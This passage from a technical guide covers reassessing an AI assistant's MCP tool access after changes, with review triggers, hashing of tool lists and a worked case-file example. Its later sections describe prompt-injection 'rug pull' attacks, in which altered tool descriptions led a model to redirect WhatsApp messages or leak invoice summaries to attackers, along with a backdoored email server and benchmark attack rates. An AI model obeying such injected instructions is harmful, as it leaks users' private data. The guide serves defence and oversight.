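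A new source of untrusted content changes who can try to give the model instructions, even if the tool that reads the content hasn't changed. If landlords could add documents to the policy library, `search_policy` would keep the same name, description and account, but the assessors would lose their reason for trusting its results.

A new server that is harmless on its own can be dangerous when combined with the others. Shen and colleagues point out that someone who manipulates the model gains the combined capabilities of all its loaded tools. The review should therefore cover everything connected to the host and include a new count of the paths for data theft.

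The last trigger in the table covers changes made by people who may not know the assistant exists. In one of the Canadian guide's examples, an agent drafts replies to clients and routes their requests. Its designers meant it only to draft, but some reply and routing actions in the ticketing system automatically mark a request as resolved. During a surge in demand, the agent starts closing requests this way, and some clients receive incomplete service. The benefit office would have a similar problem if another team set up a program to post every saved draft at five o'clock. The letter account could still only create drafts, but nobody would check them before they reached claimants.

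### Slow accumulation

Access can also grow through small changes that each look reasonable. The MCP-38 catalogue by Shen and colleagues describes a scenario in which a server starts with read-only access to GitHub repositories. A new feature needs write access, and somebody grants it. The developers later withdraw the feature but leave the permission in place. An attacker who then steals the credential can change code in the repositories, even though the server no longer needs write access.

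The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describes a procurement agent whose owners evaluate its permissions only when they first deploy it. Over time, other agents start to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in its workflow, inherits the agent's access to contracts and payments, and leaves logs that look legitimate. The scenario is an illustration and doesn't show how often this happens.

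To catch gradual growth, the office has to compare the system with the state that the assessors approved, not with its state before the latest change. If the office ignored any increase in accessible files of 10% or less, nineteen increases of 10% would take the case account from 4,000 files to more than 24,000 without prompting a review. Under the written limit of 4,500, the first increase, to 4,400, would not prompt a review, but the second, to 4,840, would.

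Expiry dates also help. Shen and colleagues suggest limiting how long role assignments last, to 90 days for example, and regularly reviewing which permissions the system uses. If write access had lapsed after 90 days, someone would have had to ask for it again and might have noticed that the feature was gone. The office can also make removing the extra permission a required step in withdrawing a feature.

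### What needs only a log entry

Many changes leave the limits and safeguards intact, and the office can record them without a reassessment. Examples are a renewed token with the same scopes, a security patch that leaves the tools' definitions and behaviour unchanged, and extra computing capacity. Each entry should state what changed, who approved it and why it stayed within the limits. "Routine update" is too vague, because a later reviewer could not tell whether anyone had checked the token's scopes.

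Removing a tool or narrowing a permission also usually needs only a log entry, and the office should be free to do either immediately if it suspects a problem. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026), a proposed method for deciding how to deploy AI agents, similarly allows a protective response to narrow or suspend an agent's activity but requires a new decision for any expansion.

Reducing access can also cause harm. If the assistant could no longer read uploaded documents, it might draft letters asking claimants for papers they had already sent. A reduction therefore needs a review if the assessment relied on the access the office is removing.

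### Partial review or full reassessment

A change that crosses a limit doesn't always require the office to repeat the whole assessment. Three outcomes are enough for most cases:

| Outcome | When it applies | What the office does |
|---|---|---|
| Log | The system stays within its limits and every safeguard remains | Records the change and the reason for this classification |
| Partial review | The change crosses a limit or weakens a safeguard, but reviewers can name the conclusions it affects | Reopens those conclusions, tests the change and updates the limits before using it |
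| Full reassessment | The system's purpose changes, it can do lasting harm without a person checking the action, or reviewers cannot tell which conclusions still hold | Repeats the whole assessment before using the change |

Cuneo and colleagues give an example of a partial review at a fictional bank, whose assistant explains customers' bills and arranges payments that customers approve. When the bank adds a new source of bills, it has to repeat its checks on where the data comes from, prompt injection, privacy, the supplier and the quality of answers. It can reuse its earlier work on payment approvals if payments still follow the same route. The assistant may not use the new source until the bank has closed the gaps. If the assistant instead traded investments for customers, the bank would need an updated statement of purpose and a separate authorisation.

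The method saves work only if the reviewers are right about what the change does not affect. Cuneo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has empirically validated the method. The example is invented, so it shows how a partial review could work but not whether such reviews catch the important problems.

The benefit office could classify five changes to its assistant as follows. The last row assumes the office first added `send_letter` with a prompt for a caseworker to approve each letter.

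| Change | Effect on limits and safeguards | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Staff update the policy library; tool definitions and credentials stay the same | None, because staff still write all the documents | Log |
| The case account goes from 4,000 to 24,000 files; the tool list stays the same | Exceeds the namespace and the maximum number of files | Partial review |
| The office adds `send_letter`, with approval of each letter | Adds a tool, a permission to send and an outward channel | Partial review |
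| The office adds `update_case_status`, which can affect payments | Adds write access and brings the payment system within reach | Full reassessment |
| The office switches off approval of `send_letter` | Removes the check on an action that the office cannot undo | Full reassessment |

For the wider case account, the reviewers would reopen the entries on affected people, languages, complaints and the size of a possible leak. They would expand this partial review into a full reassessment if claims in the new districts worked so differently that they no longer trusted their conclusions about the assistant's errors.

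Even a clerical tool like `update_case_status` could cut off payments if a nightly program stops them for every case marked "suspended". If the assistant wrongly suspended 60 cases an hour through an eight-hour day, 480 households could lose a payment before anyone returned to work. The assistant would also move from helping caseworkers to taking actions that affect claims, which could bring further legal duties.

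Switching off approval of `send_letter` adds no tool, permission or namespace, and leaves the path count at two. But it would move the assistant from level 2 (acting with approval) to level 3 (acting within set bounds without approval of each action) on the 0-to-4 scale that Cuneo and colleagues use for an agent's authorised independence. The earlier partial review of `send_letter` would no longer be valid, because it assumed a caseworker would read every letter.

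The office should review pending changes together. If one team reviewed the wider case account and another reviewed `send_letter`, the first might assume that data could not leave the system, and the second that a leak could expose at most 4,000 files. Both assumptions would be wrong once both changes were in place.

Replaying logs of an AI agent's past work may not be enough to assess a proposed change. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested two stricter rules that would block some of an agent's actions but let it try again. A log of 7,200 episodes was not enough to decide on either rule, because it could not show how the agent would respond to the new refusals. Rerunning only the affected episodes from saved states led to the same decisions as a live test, with half as many calls to the agent.

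The study was about tighter controls, but logs have a similar gap when access widens, because records from before the office added `send_letter` contain no calls to it. Reviewers could rerun old tasks in a test environment with the new tool connected and count how often the assistant tries to send a letter when the caseworker asked only for a draft.

### Calendar reviews, event triggers and limits approved in advance

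A calendar review takes place on a fixed date, whether or not anyone has noticed a change, so it can catch an unreported permission or a gradual shift in how staff use the assistant. But if changes are spread evenly through the year, they wait six months on average for an annual review, and almost twelve in the worst case.

An event trigger can prompt a review before a change takes effect, but only if the person making the change reports it or the office detects it. Someone must also classify the change correctly, which a separate database team may not do.

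Limits approved in advance let an organisation plan for growth. The benefit office could assess all six districts now, open only North, and set conditions for adding each of the others, such as a separate account and a test in the languages its claimants use. Opening a district that met its conditions would then need only a log entry. As with a provider's conformity assessment, this works only for changes that the assessors can describe and test. If the limits are too broad, the system could change a great deal without prompting a reassessment.

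Official schemes combine these methods. In its *AI use case impact assessment*, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency requires federal agencies to check and update an assessment when a use changes materially in scope, usage or operation, and to review high-risk uses at least every 12 months. The policy also advises agencies to watch for changes that suppliers make, and suggests using contracts to obtain information about updates.

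Under NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), security and privacy authorisations for US federal systems can run until a set date or until an event that the organisation has defined. NIST considers a new authorisation unnecessary if continuous monitoring gives officials the information they need to manage the risks from changes. This applies only if the organisation has already reviewed the whole system from scratch and has a working monitoring programme. An office that has never properly assessed its AI assistant would need to do so first, even if it had installed a monitoring tool.

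The benefit office would probably do best to write the limits first, trigger a reassessment when a change crosses them, and hold an annual review to find changes the triggers missed. If the review finds an unreported change, the office should also work out why nobody reported it, since later changes could go unreported for the same reason.

### The risk of rubber-stamping

A long list of triggers could make reviews worse. Reviewers who receive a form for every small change may sign without reading, just as users approve tool calls out of habit. Shen and colleagues list this kind of fatigue as a threat because attackers can hide a dangerous request among routine ones. People can also avoid reviews by describing their changes as minor.

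OWASP's *NIST SP 800 37r1 FPD Appendix F* (2009), a wiki page of comments on a NIST draft, includes a warning from Walter Houser about requiring a new authorisation after every "significant change". Houser wrote that many people had concluded that no change was significant, largely to avoid the process, and that agencies might delay valuable upgrades for the same reason. This is one person's account, but the incentive he describes is plausible.

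In *Delivering Significant Change* (2026), FedRAMP, the US government's programme for authorising cloud services, announced that providers would no longer need the government's permission before improving their own services. It described the old requirement as one of the largest incentives to build separate versions for government customers, who then had to wait for new features.

The replacement rules, in FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), match the amount of notice to the change:

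- Routine changes need no formal notice.
- "Adaptive" changes, such as a larger than usual software update, require notice within ten business days after completion.
- "Transformative" changes, which alter the service's risk profile, require a first notice at least 30 business days before work starts and a second at least ten business days before.
- A change to the service's certification class requires a new assessment.

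Providers classify their own changes but must keep records that FedRAMP can inspect. In an emergency, they can make the change first and send the notices afterwards. In one of the rules' AI examples, adding a model to an approved AI service is adaptive if it doesn't expose federal customers' data to new services. In another, a new AI capability that affects that data in a different way is transformative.

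The benefit office could copy FedRAMP's grading, but it should be careful with the examples. FedRAMP lists refreshing access tokens and updating firewall rules as routine, but for an AI system with tools, a refreshed token might carry extra scopes and a new firewall rule might allow internet access. FedRAMP's *RFC-0009 Significant Change Notification Technical Assistance*, a 2025 draft, warns against using its examples as a checklist. Notice after a change also suits cloud customers better than claimants, because an agency that dislikes the change can stop using the service, while a claimant cannot choose another benefit office.

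To avoid rubber-stamping, the office should do few full reassessments and make the smaller reviews specific. Someone reviewing the wider case account should state how many households a leak could affect, which takes more thought than ticking "risk considered". A person who did not request the change should check a sample of the log entries, because the team that wants a new tool has a reason to call it routine. The office can also track how often reviews lead to a refusal or a narrower permission. If 50 reviews in a row changed nothing, the triggers might be too broad or the reviewers might be approving requests without reading them.

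### The triggers in Microsoft's template

The review triggers in Microsoft's *AI Agent Impact Assessment Template* can miss changes in what an agent can access. The template accompanies the Agent Governance Toolkit, Microsoft's open-source project for controlling agents while they run. It covers the agent's purpose, the people affected, data, fairness, approvals and human oversight. Its final section lists five events that can trigger a review: a major version change, a policy update, an incident, a regulatory change and the passing of a year.

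"Policy update" is the most useful of these for tool access, although the template doesn't define it. Elsewhere, the template calls for the agent's policy file and recommends storing the assessment beside it. If the benefit office kept its tool allowlist in that file, adding `send_letter` or `update_case_status` would probably count as a policy update. Switching off approval of letters would probably count too, if the approval rule was in the same file. But if a caseworker turned off the approval prompt by choosing "always allow" in the host, the policy file wouldn't change.

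The template's list of triggers would miss the change to the case account's access, because an administrator makes it in the council's database, behind the MCP server, and the assistant's version and policy file stay the same. The office would not assess access to the extra 20,000 files until the annual review, unless an incident or a new regulation came first. The template also has a field for whether the agent runs in development, staging or production, but doesn't list a move between them as a trigger.

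The template also gives the wrong bill number for the Colorado AI Act. It lists SB 21-169, a 2021 law on insurers' use of consumer data and algorithms. The AI Act was SB 24-205, which the state has since replaced.

Microsoft's *Managing and governing Agents*, a presentation on how the company oversees agents internally, includes "permissions reach" and "user or maker identity" in its risk assessment. An office using the public template could add a change in either one to the list of review triggers, along with any removal of an approval or safeguard.

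## Detecting a change and revising the assessment

A trigger is useful only if somebody notices the change, which can be difficult with MCP servers. In its May 2026 guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warns that a trusted server's capabilities or access to data can often change without approval. Users often don't hear about the change, whether it is malicious or well meant. A server that was harmless when the benefit office approved it could later start reading sensitive files "without triggering any review".

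### What the protocol reveals

Each `tools/list` reply contains the tools that the server currently offers, and the Model Context Protocol specification allows that set to change. Hosts can pick up new tools this way, which is called *dynamic tool discovery*. If the supplier of the case server adds a tool in the morning, the assistant could be using it by the afternoon without anyone at the office installing anything. The NSA advises caution with this feature unless the host verifies where a tool comes from or checks that it is authorised.

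A server can announce that its list has changed by sending this message:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "method": "notifications/tools/list_changed"
}
```

The message doesn't identify the tool or describe the change, so the client has to request the list again and compare it with the previous one. Only clients that have opened a subscription receive the message. The specification recommends sending it but doesn't require it, and a malicious server can withhold it. The office should therefore request the list on its own schedule rather than rely on these messages.

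A host may reuse a stored tool list until the lifetime in `ttlMs` runs out, so a check that reads the host's copy may get an old version. The list can also vary with the caller's authorization, so each login needs its own baseline for comparison.

### Changes behind an unchanged definition

A tool's definition describes how to call the tool, but the server's code determines what the call does. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, sent identical calls to different releases of real servers. The relevant definition was the same in the November and December 2025 releases of the MCP project's reference server for Git, but when a call included one particular argument, the November release created a file and the December release rejected the call. An older release of DBHub, a database server, changed data even in read-only mode, while a newer one blocked the change.

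In both cases the newer release was safer, so going back to an older version can also widen what a tool does. On GitHub's server, too, a `create_repository` call that contains only a name creates a private repository in version 1.4 but a public one in version 1.3. A company that returned to version 1.3 after a fault could start publishing its code with calls that used to be safe. Setting `private: true` in every call avoids the problem.

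The server can change while a person is deciding whether to approve a call. Kim and Kang had a model prepare a call to an invented tool without naming a recipient, because the default recipient was safe. They then switched the server to a version with a different default before anyone approved the call. The host kept the prepared call, and all 12 calls delayed this way used the new default. An office should avoid updating a server while approvals are pending, or have the host prepare those calls again.

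Other changes happen in the systems behind the server. When an administrator widens a database account's access, the tool definitions stay the same, and the account's entry may not change either. Many databases grant permissions through roles, so if an administrator gives the role "case reader" access to payment notes, every account with that role can read them. A record that says only "role: case reader" would not show the change.

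A change on the machine that runs a server can also alter what the server can access. *ProbeID* (2026) reports an experiment that repeated the same calls to 16 servers for 77 days. By day 22, seven tools' responses had drifted, and they were still different at every later check, although all the servers still reported their original versions. On day 69, the list of directories that a file server could access also changed, because of a change on the machine, not in the server.

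### Two tools that changed after approval

In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs connected the programming assistant Cursor to two MCP servers. One could read and send WhatsApp messages. The other, which the researchers had written, offered a random fact of the day. *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (Invariant Labs, 2025) reports that the second server gave a harmless description of its tool when it first started. The next time it started, it supplied a new description containing instructions for the model to redirect outgoing WhatsApp messages to the attacker's number and include earlier messages in the text. Invariant Labs uses the term *rug pull* for a description that changes after the client has approved the tool.

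The model followed the new description without calling the fact tool. Cursor prompted the user to confirm the outgoing message, but the window showed an unfamiliar phone number and what looked like the word "Hi". The user would have had to scroll right to see the stolen messages.

Comparing the full tool description at every start, and withholding the tool after any change, would have stopped this attack. Pinning the server to one version, or comparing descriptions only when a new version came out, would not have helped, because the same program supplied both descriptions. A sandbox around the malicious server would not have helped either, because the messages left through the legitimate one.

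Microsoft (2026) describes how the same technique could work in a finance department. A team approves an outside server that checks suppliers' bank details. The server's developer later adds a hidden instruction to the tool's description to summarise the last thirty unpaid invoices and attach the summary to each request. When an analyst asks a routine question, they get a normal answer, but the server also passes the summary to an attacker. Microsoft presents this as an attack pattern and names no victim. It recommends reviewing a changed description as strictly as a change to the agent's own instructions, because the model reads both.

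The code of postmark-mcp, the unofficial email server that Errico and colleagues mention, changed while the tool looked the same. Its developer copied the official server of the email service Postmark and published the copy under the same name on npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. According to Koi, the security company that found the problem, versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked properly, but version 1.0.16 added one line that sent the developer a blind copy of every email.

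Comparing tool definitions would not have revealed the change. The office could have caught it by staying on version 1.0.15 until someone had compared the two versions' code. After installation, the email service's records would have shown an extra recipient on every message. Checking the publisher would have exposed the problem even earlier, because Postmark kept its official server in a separate GitHub repository.

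Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were affected, based on 1,500 downloads a week and a guess that 20% of them were in use. The Hacker News (2025) reports 1,643 downloads in total and dates the first upload to 15 September 2025. Its report appeared that month, so all 15 clean versions came out within about two weeks. The package therefore never had a long record of safe releases that might justify trust, and an office that waited a month before adopting new packages would have avoided it. After Koi contacted the developer, the package disappeared from npm, but copies already installed kept working. To remove them, an organisation needed a record of which version ran on which machine.

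### Why hosts and registries miss such changes

*SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) examines how eight products respond when an approved tool begins to accept more than it did before. The team's test server removed a restriction from a file-reading tool and added a web address argument, but kept the tool's name and description. Six of the products do not ask the user to approve the tool again, and the team could not determine what the other two, Claude Desktop and Cursor, do. VS Code, for instance, keeps an approval as long as the tool's identifier stays the same. The team ran four of the products and relied on source code or documentation for the others.

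The official registry doesn't store tool definitions, so comparing its entries can't reveal a new tool or argument. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, compared successive versions of 8,900 servers and found that 40.6% had changed a description or address while keeping the same identifier. Many of these changes were probably harmless rewording, but 370 servers (4.2%) had moved to a different host under the same name. Registry publishers need only prove that they own a code repository or web domain, as Errico and colleagues point out, and nobody reviews the code.

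Stricter registries would still miss some changes. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) gives the rug pull as an example. A registry can examine only the description and interface that a publisher submits, but the harmful behaviour appears when the tool runs. The paper therefore assigns the second line of defence to the host.

### Recording what the office approved

The office needs its own record of the approved state, stored where the assistant can't change it. The record should include:

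- the complete tool definitions, for each login
- the version of each server and its dependencies, with a hash of the installed files
- the scopes of each token, as the authorization server reports them
- the effective permissions of each account, including everything its roles allow
- the network rules, and the address of each remote server
- the host's settings, such as the model, the allowed tools and any "always allow" choices

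A *hash* is a short code calculated from a file or text. Even a small change to the text gives a different code, so two long lists can be compared at a glance. This Python function calculates one for a tool list:

```python
import hashlib, json

def fingerprint(tools):
    tools = sorted(tools, key=lambda tool: tool["name"])
    text = json.dumps(tools, sort_keys=True)
    return hashlib.sha256(text.encode()).hexdigest()
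```

The function sorts the tools first because the specification recommends but doesn't require that servers keep them in the same order, and a new order alone shouldn't raise an alarm. Since a hash shows that something changed but not what, the office should also keep the tool definitions.

Once the record exists, the office can do four things with it.

1. Compare the current state with the record whenever a server starts, whenever someone installs a new or older version, and every night. The nightly comparison is for changes that come with no release, such as a wider database account.
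2. Block any tool that is missing from the record or whose definition no longer matches it. The host should hide the tool from the model and refuse calls to it until someone approves the new definition.
3. Log every step-up grant, with the user, the new scope and the task that needed it. Because tokens tend to accumulate scopes, the nightly comparison should also check each token's full list against the assessed limits.
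4. Make test calls with known correct results. The office could ask `read_case` for a file in another district every night and expect a refusal.

Ameur and colleagues built a program that sits between the host and a server and does the blocking. It added about half a millisecond to each call. The NSA recommends logging each call's exact arguments and the identities involved, with hashes of the results where feasible. It also recommends scanning the network regularly and comparing successive reports, which can reveal a server that somebody installed without telling anyone.

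Using servers' past behaviour to decide which ones to check is risky. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) tracked registry descriptions for 89 days and found that a schedule based on earlier changes missed too many later ones. The study recommends tying each approval to the exact text of the description and checking every server at regular intervals.

Staying on an approved version means keeping its flaws. An office that refused every update to the reference Git server would still be running the release that created files when it shouldn't. Security fixes need a fast review, and the office can switch off the affected tool until it is done.

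Shen and colleagues list several ways a server can change after approval, including a new description, a redirected address, altered code and a compromised dependency. The table also includes changes the organisation makes itself.

| Change | What reveals it | Does the tool-list hash change? |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier rewrites a description | Comparison of definitions at every start | Yes |
| The supplier adds a tool or an argument | Comparison of definitions at every start | Yes |
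| The supplier changes the code of an installed server | New version or file hash, then a comparison of the code | Not necessarily |
| The operator of a remote server changes its code | Test calls, or a notice required by contract | Not necessarily |
| A server moves to another host | Comparison of recorded addresses | Not necessarily |
| A user grants another scope | The authorization server's log | Only if the server shows more tools to that token |
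| An administrator widens an account or role | Comparison of effective permissions, and a test call that should fail | No |
| A firewall rule opens internet access | Comparison of network rules, and an attempted connection | No |
| A caseworker chooses "always allow" | Comparison of host settings | No |
| Another team's program starts posting saved drafts | That system's list of scheduled jobs, or a question to its owner | No |

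Remote servers are the hardest to check, because the office can't inspect their code or hold them at an approved version. Test calls may miss a change that affects only certain users or certain days. The sleeper attack on WhatsApp could have used such a condition, according to Invariant Labs. A contractual duty to announce changes is therefore worth having for a remote server that handles sensitive data, though it only works if the supplier is honest. Logs also offer some protection. Microsoft suggests recording an agent's normal behaviour and raising an alert when it contacts new addresses, sends more data in its arguments or makes unusual queries.

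### How many questions a comparison raises

A strict comparison can produce so many approval requests that people stop reading them. Ameur and colleagues examined 604 releases of 39 public servers from January 2025 to September 2026 and counted how often four rules would require a new approval of an existing tool.

| When the rule asks | Questions | What it misses within the definition |
|---|---|---|
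| Any part of the definition changed | 2,004 | Nothing |
| The input schema changed | 1,197 | Rewritten descriptions |
| The tool might accept something new | 645 | Rewritten descriptions |
| Old calls might stop working | 617 | Rewritten descriptions and 412 changes that let a tool accept more |

The last rule relies on the usual test of whether an update is compatible, but that is the wrong test for authority. In version 0.1.35 of Desktop Commander, a server that runs commands on the user's computer, the `execute_command` tool gained an optional argument for choosing the shell, the program that interprets a command. Every old call still worked, but a rule the office had written for commands in one shell might not be safe for another.

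The third rule is the team's own proposal. It raises roughly a third as many questions as the strictest rule and would have detected the new shell argument. But it does not check descriptions, so on its own it would have missed the attack on WhatsApp.

The benefit office can probably handle the workload of the strictest rule. The 2,004 questions average two or three per server per month, and 807 of them concern only a description or title, which takes little time to read. The average is rough because the team sampled at most 20 releases of each package and nearly all the questions came from third-party servers. An organisation with hundreds of servers might use the third rule for input schemas and a separate check for descriptions.

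### Revising the assessment

When the comparison finds a difference that crosses a limit or weakens a safeguard, the office has to decide whether to accept it. These steps suit both a partial review and a full reassessment:

1. *Hold the change.* Keep the new version out of use or restore the old access. If the change is already live, search the logs for anything the assistant did with it.
2. *Update the inventory.* Record the proposed access in every layer that it affects, including the systems beyond the one that changed.
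3. *Name the people newly affected.* "More claimants" is too vague. The reviewers need to know who they are and how they differ from the people already covered.
4. *Recount the paths* for data theft, with every tool connected to the host.
5. *Test the change in a copy of the system,* using invented data. The tests should include ordinary work as well as attacks.
6. *Decide.* Someone who didn't request the change approves it, approves it with conditions, or refuses it.
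7. *Record the decision,* with its reasons and the options that the office rejected. The approved state becomes the new baseline.
8. *Set an expiry date* after which the access ends unless somebody renews it.

The reviewers should identify the affected people before testing, because who they are determines what to test. If some of the new claimants send documents in another language, the test should include documents in that language.

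### What security benchmarks add

Published benchmarks can help with the fifth step, but they can't replace it. *MCPSECBENCH* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 kinds of attack on three hosts, running each 15 times. An attack succeeded if it made the system break one of the paper's security requirements. The rug pull worked on all three hosts. The table shows how many of the 15 attempts succeeded with no added defence and then with each of two published defences, MCIP and FAN.

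| Host and model | No added defence | With MCIP | With FAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop, Claude Opus 4.5 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI, GPT-4.1 | 11 | 12 | 14 |
| Cursor, default model | 14 | 15 | 10 |

Both defences stopped the attack on Claude Desktop but did little or nothing elsewhere, so a product that works in one host may not work in another. With only 15 attempts, small differences such as 11 against 12 aren't meaningful. Across the attacks the team tested them on, MCIP protected the system 17.9% of the time on average and FAN 28.9%. The models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, so the success rates don't show how a current assistant would do.

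The benchmark in *SchemaCaps*, published in November 2026, tests the detection of changes rather than resistance to attacks. Ameur and colleagues generated 600 changes to input schemas and found by exhaustive checking that 330 of them let a tool accept new inputs. An earlier version of their rule missed 27 of the 330. The corrected rule caught all 330, as well as all 333 such changes in a second set from the same generator. In the first set, it also raised 123 unnecessary questions about the 270 changes that did not let the tool accept new inputs. In a separate demonstration, a server changed its behaviour without changing its schema, and every rule missed the change.

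If the case account grew from one district to six, every score on both benchmarks would stay the same, because the model, host, tools and schemas would be the same. A pass also doesn't show who receives the letters, or whether a caseworker can correct a mistake before a tenant misses the rent.

A score can also misrepresent what it is supposed to measure. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) examines how a reproducible security test may still report a result that depends partly on its own labels. For example, a test that counted every call to a tool labelled "malicious" as a leak would record a leak even when no data had left the system. When the office runs its own tests, it should check the effect itself, such as whether another household's details appear in a draft.

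*From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) has two features worth copying. It counts blocked attacks and completed legitimate tasks separately, since an assistant that refused everything would score perfectly on attacks alone. It also includes an experiment in which each failed attack was tried a second time, with new wording based on the first attempt.

### From 4,000 case files to 24,000

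Suppose the benefit office's assistant still has its four original tools. On Tuesday 10 November 2026, a database administrator widens the case account from the North district to all six, so that caseworkers can cover for colleagues elsewhere. Each district has 4,000 files. Nobody tells the person responsible for the assistant. That night, the comparison produces this report:

```diff
  tool list (sha256)         4f9c...e21b    unchanged
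  case server version        2.3.1          unchanged
  case account permissions   read           unchanged
- case account namespace     North district
- files it can read          4,000
+ case account namespace     all six districts
+ files it can read          24,000
```

The tool-list hash is the same because the server still offers the same four tools with the same definitions. The change appears in the record of the account's permissions. The nightly test call confirms it, because `read_case` returned a file from the South district when the request should have been refused. The new total is far above the written limit of 4,500 files, so the office starts a partial review.

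On Wednesday morning, the administrator restores the old access. The log shows that caseworkers had opened three files from other districts through the assistant, all to cover for absent colleagues. The reviewers note this and add the proposed access to the inventory. It would increase the assistant's reach sixfold, from 4,000 to 24,000.

The people newly affected are the claimants in the other five districts. In one of those districts, many claimants send documents in a language the office never tested. The reviewers also find that far more people could now upload a document for the model to read, so more people could try to give it hidden instructions.

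The path count stays at zero because the assistant still has no way to send information out on its own. But if a caseworker overlooked another household's details in a draft letter, those details could now come from any of 24,000 files instead of 4,000.

The reviewers then build a copy of the system with invented files and rerun 300 typical questions. The assistant opens the wrong household's file twice when it can reach only the North files. When one account covers all six districts, it does so 11 times, mostly because claimants in different districts have the same name. These errors involve no attacker, and the reviewers could not have predicted the increase by comparing tool definitions.

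Next they try giving each district its own account and its own copy of the case server, and each caseworker's assistant connects only to the server for the district they are working in. The number of wrong files falls back to two. An instruction hidden in an uploaded document could then reach at most one district's files in a session. Caseworkers can still cover for colleagues, but they have to switch districts first.

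The reviewers also test 40 invented documents in the untested language. The assistant misreads a date or an amount in six of them, so they add a condition that a caseworker who reads the language checks those documents. The head of the benefit office, who hadn't requested the change, signs the decision on 27 November:

```yaml
decision: approved with conditions
system: housing-benefit-assistant
change: read access to six districts instead of one
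files_in_reach: {before: 4000, after: 24000}
files_per_session: {before: 4000, after: 4000}
paths_for_data_theft: {before: 0, after: 0}
newly_affected:
  - claimants in five more districts
  - claimants whose documents are in a language not tested before
evidence:
  - wrong file opened in 2 of 300 questions (11 with one shared account)
  - date or amount misread in 6 of 40 documents in the new language
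conditions:
  - one account and one copy of the case server per district
  - no account may exceed 4,500 files
  - a caseworker who reads the language checks those documents
rejected: one account for all six districts
signed: head of the benefit office, 2026-11-27
expires: 2027-05-27
```

The administrator sets the five new accounts to expire on the same date, so the extra access will end even if everyone forgets the review. Before the new districts go live, the office records the six accounts as its new baseline and runs the test call once for each. The calls must show that no account can retrieve a file from another district.
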